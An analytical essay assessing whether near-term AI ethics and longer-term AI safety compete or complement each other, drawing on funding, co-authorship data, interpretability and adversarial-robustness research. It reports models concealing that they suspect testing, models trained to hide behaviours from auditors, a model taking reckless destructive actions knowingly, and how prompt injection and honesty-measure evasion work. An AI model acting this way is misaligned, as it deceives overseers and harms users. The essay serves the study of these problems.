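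The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, lists privacy, algorithmic bias and superintelligence as AI safety issues, then states that with limited funding and too few researchers "trade-offs in research are inevitable". Taken alone, the interviewer's statement contradicts Krakovna, but the work it introduces compares ways of reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. If AGI is five years away, researchers should perhaps concentrate on essentials such as making AI systems more transparent, whereas with thirty years they can do more theory. When Cotton-Barratt says that people have more leverage over "near-term scenarios", he means futures in which AGI arrives soon. The interview shows competition within longer-term safety, about which Krakovna made no claim.

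### Researchers

Money may no longer be the main shortage in longer-term AI safety. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but have too few advisers to find and vet projects. Recruiters have an incentive to stress a staff shortage, but if the post is right, immediate and longer-term safety are more likely to compete for people than for grants.

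Krakovna considered the drain of researchers negligible in 2018 because the longer-term field was so small. Funders are now paying to enlarge it. Kairos, an organisation founded in 2024 to bring talented people into AI safety, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, according to Manifund. How many researchers the immediate-term field loses depends on where the recruits come from. Research on bias loses someone if a recruit is a doctoral student who would have studied hiring algorithms, but not if the recruit is a programmer leaving an advertising company.

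Roytburg and Miller's study gives a rough idea of the two communities' present size. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. They classify a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords come from one list, and as mixed if they come from both. They classify authors the same way, using all of each author's papers together.

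| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors of two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

By this count, safety is no longer a very small field and has about a third more single-field authors than ethics. But one paper in six years is enough to be counted, and many of these people may mostly do other work. The safety keywords also include "explainability" and "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), which matter for existing systems too. Surely far fewer people work on the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

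In the study's best-known result, 83.1% of collaborations link two authors from the same community. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%. This fits Krakovna's view that the two problems attract different kinds of people.

Roytburg and Miller's result is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because they label authors by their papers, and co-authors share papers. If two people write a paper about jailbreaking together, both pick up safety keywords from it, which pushes them towards the same label whatever their other interests. They checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffled labels no longer come from the authors' joint papers, so this check can't correct for the problem.

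They also describe the figure incorrectly, writing that these collaborations are between authors who focus exclusively on safety or on ethics. By their own rule, a safety-only author and an ethics-only author cannot have written a paper together, so comparing only those two groups would give 100%. They seem to have placed the mixed authors on one side or the other. Their separate figures, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, also suggest this. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, these imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Together that makes 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, with no third group.

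Mixed authors, who have used the vocabulary of both fields, make up 51% of those with two or more papers, the only authors included in the network. That doesn't seem like two separate kinds of people. But the 51% is inflated, because a single stray keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed, and people who write more are more likely to use one. The two groups probably overlap a good deal but are distinct at the edges.

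Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields depend on very few people. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of these chains. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the same 5% still lay on 86.4%. So most of this dependence is a general feature of research networks, where a few prolific authors connect everyone.

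Chains of up to five steps connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, which is a better sign of distance. But they connect an even smaller share of pairs within ethics, 15.0%.

All this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two fields are "natural allies". Allies don't have to write papers together, and Roytburg and Miller accept that co-authorship misses other kinds of exchange. Still, if the two fields had been working towards a common goal, as Krakovna hoped, their members should be at least as close as they would be by chance.

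The study can't show whether one field takes researchers from the other. It pools six years of papers, so a researcher who gave up work on bias for alignment in 2023 looks the same as one who does both every year. Sorting each author's papers by date would separate the two, but it would still miss a student who would have written her first paper on bias if a safety programme hadn't recruited her. Programmes that pay people to switch could identify such cases by asking applicants what they would do without the money.

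## Research that serves current and future systems

The two communities rarely write papers together, but they could benefit from the same research. For example, both could use a tool that explains a biased decision today and detects a dangerous model later. Krakovna's claim of mutual benefit depends heavily on her two cases of such research, interpretability and adversarial examples. Both fields have since produced eight years of results that can be used to test her claim.

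### Interpretability

An interpretability method uses a model, or data from inside it, to produce an explanation that a person can use. The simplest case is a lender's scoring formula. Suppose that for one applicant, income adds 2 points, existing debts subtract 1 and the postcode subtracts 3. The total is −2, and the lender refuses the loan. An auditor can see from this breakdown that the postcode decided the case, since the total would have been +1 without it. If postcodes in that city follow racial lines, the auditor has found a likely source of discrimination.

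A large neural network has no such breakdown. Between input and output, it computes long lists of unlabeled numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate these into English using two more models, both built from copies of the one under study. The first generates a description of the activations, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction as close as possible, so the description has to contain information about the activations. After training, the reconstructions score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average and 1 means a perfect copy.

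Such a translation would help someone check an advanced model for hidden aims that its behaviour may not reveal. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that a misaligned model, one that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions, may behave well on purpose to pass their tests. Honest and deceptive behaviour should still come from different computations. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from AGI, and Krakovna is one of its core contributors.

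The two auditors need different standards of proof. The loan auditor knows what to look for and can confirm the finding by changing the postcode and rerunning the formula. The auditor looking for hidden aims may not know what the aim would be, and can't treat a clean result as proof of safety because the tool may have missed something. Shah and colleagues accept low-confidence methods for investigating a known failure, but they want high confidence when deciding whether a model is safe to release. They judge interpretability to be very far from providing that confidence.

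The same tool can help researchers study problems in both current and future systems. Early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, an ordinary bug in a current product. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. The tool also found signs that the model suspected it was being tested and didn't say so, which matters to anyone who fears that an AI will behave well only when observed.

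The descriptions can also be wrong. For example, they may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Nobody can directly observe what a model suspects, so the researchers tested the method indirectly. The descriptions mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the evaluations were more realistic. This is good evidence that the method detects something real, but not a guarantee for any single model.

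Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretability had not yet made such safety checks possible. By February 2026, Anthropic was trying out several interpretability methods as practical tools in its safety assessment of Opus 4.6, according to the model's system card, the test report published with it. In a later system card, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive". This is useful because a tester who saw only the actions might have attributed them to ignorance, but the finding didn't stop the behaviour.

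Interpretability tools look less useful in a direct comparison with other methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that they trained it not to admit. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and invented citations, are familiar faults of current chatbots. Others, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, would be more worrying in a more powerful system. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Interpretability tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained more robustly not to confess.

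The 46.9% is an average over five tools, one of which lowered the investigator's success rate on the easiest models by 11 points compared with using no tool. That tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, and the model then often confessed to faults it didn't have. The other four must therefore have raised the success rate by about 11 points on average. A tool that needs no access to a model's internals did far better. It used a second AI to write many different openings for the model to continue, and the investigator's success rate on the same models rose to 86.6%. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points.

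These results suggest that the two sides share the problem of auditing in general, and that interpretability is one way of doing it. The loan auditor who changes a postcode and reruns the formula is also testing a system from outside. The results don't undermine Krakovna's wider claim, but they make her example look weaker. The comparison may underrate interpretability, because the investigator was a fairly small model and often used its tools badly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, which came out three months later, did beat the alternatives in an auditing test, though on only one deliberately misaligned model.

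Much of this progress is also of little use to the loan auditor. A method for translating a language model's activations doesn't work on a simple scoring formula, and a lender that rents a closed model can't see its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and finished versions for some open models, which would help if the lender ran one of those models.

### Adversarial examples

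Adversarial examples exist partly because many tiny changes can add up. Take a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results to get a score. An attacker changes every input by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × average |w|

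With 1,000 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.1, changing each input by 0.01 shifts the score by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1. If the model accepts anything that scores above zero, an example that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5 and is accepted, even though each number in it changed by only 0.01.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03 if every weight has a size of 0.1. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against a deliberate attack. The attack also gets stronger as the number of inputs grows. With 100,000 inputs and the same average weight, the shift would be 100, and even a small photograph contains that many numbers. A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it often behaves much like one when the changes are small, and anyone who can see its weights can calculate which way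 to move each input.

Someone with a motive can trick a deployed classifier into passing a banned image, or make a car misread a road sign. Language models have their own versions of the problem, such as jailbreaking and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. More capable systems act on what they read, so an agent that can make payments could do much more damage than a fooled filter.

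The weakness also affects the tools for checking advanced models. Developers might want to train a model to score well on an interpretability measure of honesty, but Shah and colleagues warn that the measure would have to be "robust to optimisation". Otherwise the model might learn to fool it, much as an attacker fools an image classifier, without becoming more honest.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly search for inputs that fool the model and train it to respond correctly to them. According to Shah and colleagues, researchers used this method on image classifiers and now use it against attacks on language models. Krakovna's 2018 post lacked this kind of evidence that a method developed for the systems of the day can later be useful for far more capable ones.

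However, only a partial solution carried over. Shah and colleagues describe the robustness of image classifiers as "largely unsolved for a decade", despite more than 9,000 papers, because an attacker with full access can still easily find inputs that fool them. They doubt that anyone can make language models completely robust either, so they want developers to monitor use and restrict access as well, a lesson that may be as valuable as the method.

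Results from 2026 are also mixed. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. But on safety tests for coding and computer use, the model scored between two earlier ones, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. A benchmark also measures resistance only to the attacks it includes, and real attackers can change their methods once a defence is in place.

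### Horse manure and seat belts

Gauthier, a computer scientist, raised the main objection to Krakovna's claim later in 2018 and called this objection the "paradigmatic gap". In the 1890s, more than 100,000 horses carried people and goods around New York, and their manure threatened public health. An engineer who expected horse numbers to keep growing would have worked on clearing the streets. Cars then made the manure problem irrelevant and brought exhaust fumes instead.

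Gauthier thought AI safety could go wrong in the same way, with researchers studying problems that won't exist by the time AI becomes very powerful. Even if a problem persists, today's solution may not fit. Horses and cars both run people over, but measures against runaway horses look nothing like airbags. He listed assumptions that machine learning relied on at the time, such as that a system finishes training before anyone uses it, and that it learns by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the system's errors. He suspected that most of these assumptions would be obsolete within decades.

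Krakovna and Jan Leike, another safety researcher, discussed the objection at a London conference, and she published an account in November 2018. She replied that someone thinking about safety in the age of horses could have invented brakes, seat belts and stop lights, which would all have been useful for cars. Leike suggested imagining extremely fast horses, which might have led people to think of roads without pedestrians. The same exercise might have caused needless worry about what high speeds do to the human body. Krakovna considered that an acceptable downside of preparing early.

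They also rated each assumption on Gauthier's list from 1 to 10, once for how much safety work relied on it and once for how likely it was to hold for general AI. An assumption is dangerous if safety work relies on it heavily but it is unlikely to hold. They found only one, that an AI chooses from a set of separate actions. Safety work also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but they would have been very surprised if general AI didn't use it. Krakovna described the ratings as quick, intuitive judgments.

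She also replied that much safety work is about choosing good objectives for an AI, and so doesn't depend on gradient descent. This is a good defence of the research she and Leike were doing, but it doesn't work well for the examples in her January post. A method for translating activations needs a network that has activations, and the usual way of finding adversarial examples uses gradients, as gradient descent does. If developers stopped using neural networks, they would still look inside systems and test them against an opponent, but they would have to replace most of their current methods.

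So far, the leading systems are still neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and reinforcement learning is a large part of their training. Even the assumption that worried Krakovna and Leike has held up fairly well, because a language model writes by choosing word fragments from a fixed list. Gauthier's doubt that developers would keep building AI around separate tasks has proved more accurate than that worry, since they now train one general model and use it for thousands of jobs.

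The evidence so far therefore favors Krakovna and Leike, though eight years is too short to refute a prediction about decades. Shah and colleagues, including Krakovna, expect the current approach to continue because it is still making progress, has attracted enormous investment and has no serious rival. They concede that if another approach replaced it, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate". They thus accept Gauthier's point about how a change of technology would affect safety research, but are relying on no such change coming soon.

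Their best reason for the bet, one that neither side stressed in 2018, is that safety methods only need to last until the dangerous systems arrive. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030, which would leave little time for a new technology to take over. But they also find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research in a runaway loop, and they warn that this could produce capabilities their approach doesn't cover, too quickly for researchers to respond. The decades of change that Gauthier had in mind could then happen in a few years.

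### When the long term is near

Shorter timelines also weaken the distinction between immediate and longer-term safety in the title of Krakovna's post, which is why Häggström finds such labels misleading. He observes that the overlap between AI ethics and AI safety has become especially clear in research on large language models. A chatbot that gives biased advice today may be an early version of the system that safety researchers fear.

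Krakovna's own case for the work has moved in the same direction. In her March 2023 post on AGI alignment, the effort to make AGI pursue the aims people intend, she wrote that preserving humanity's long-term potential "was the primary motivation" for it. She used the past tense, and the post's title refers to a near-term reason. If people can have a near-term reason to work on AGI, her 2018 argument that the two problems attract different kinds of people becomes weaker, because someone who cares mainly about the next ten years might now choose either problem.

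In the DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues concentrate on protections that developers could quickly add to the systems they already build, because powerful AI may come soon. In 2018 Krakovna had to ask researchers working on current systems to keep future ones in mind, whereas under this plan current and future systems get largely the same protections.

Both of Krakovna's 2018 examples, adversarial training and interpretability, are still in the programme. Adversarial training is included as a defence against misuse and as a way to make models behave well in unfamiliar situations. Interpretability supports other defences, such as monitoring. The two can also help each other. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the most influential words in a text cut the time people needed to find adversarial examples by 35%.

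However, the paper would exclude biased lending like the loan applicant's case. It covers only harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, and it leaves out anything that already happens regularly, such as fatal car crashes. Shah and colleagues say that other risks matter too, but they think developers can handle many of these mostly by watching for problems in use and then fixing them. They also leave growing inequality to future work. Prunkl and Whittlestone found four differences between "near-term" and "long-term" work. Shorter timelines shrink the differences in capabilities and timing, but not the difference in how extreme the harms are.

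Shorter timelines may make the competition worse. *Your AI Safety Focus Is Downstream of Your AGI Timeline* argues that AI safety research is underfunded and AGI may be near, so the safer choice is to put existential risk ahead of everyday harms such as bias in hiring systems. A funder who accepted this would move money from everyday harms to existential risk, the trade-off Krakovna thought barely existed. Shared methods would reduce the loss, because a tool built to detect sabotage might also detect discrimination. But somebody still has to look for discrimination, and a team with a month to audit a new model may spend all of it looking for sabotage.
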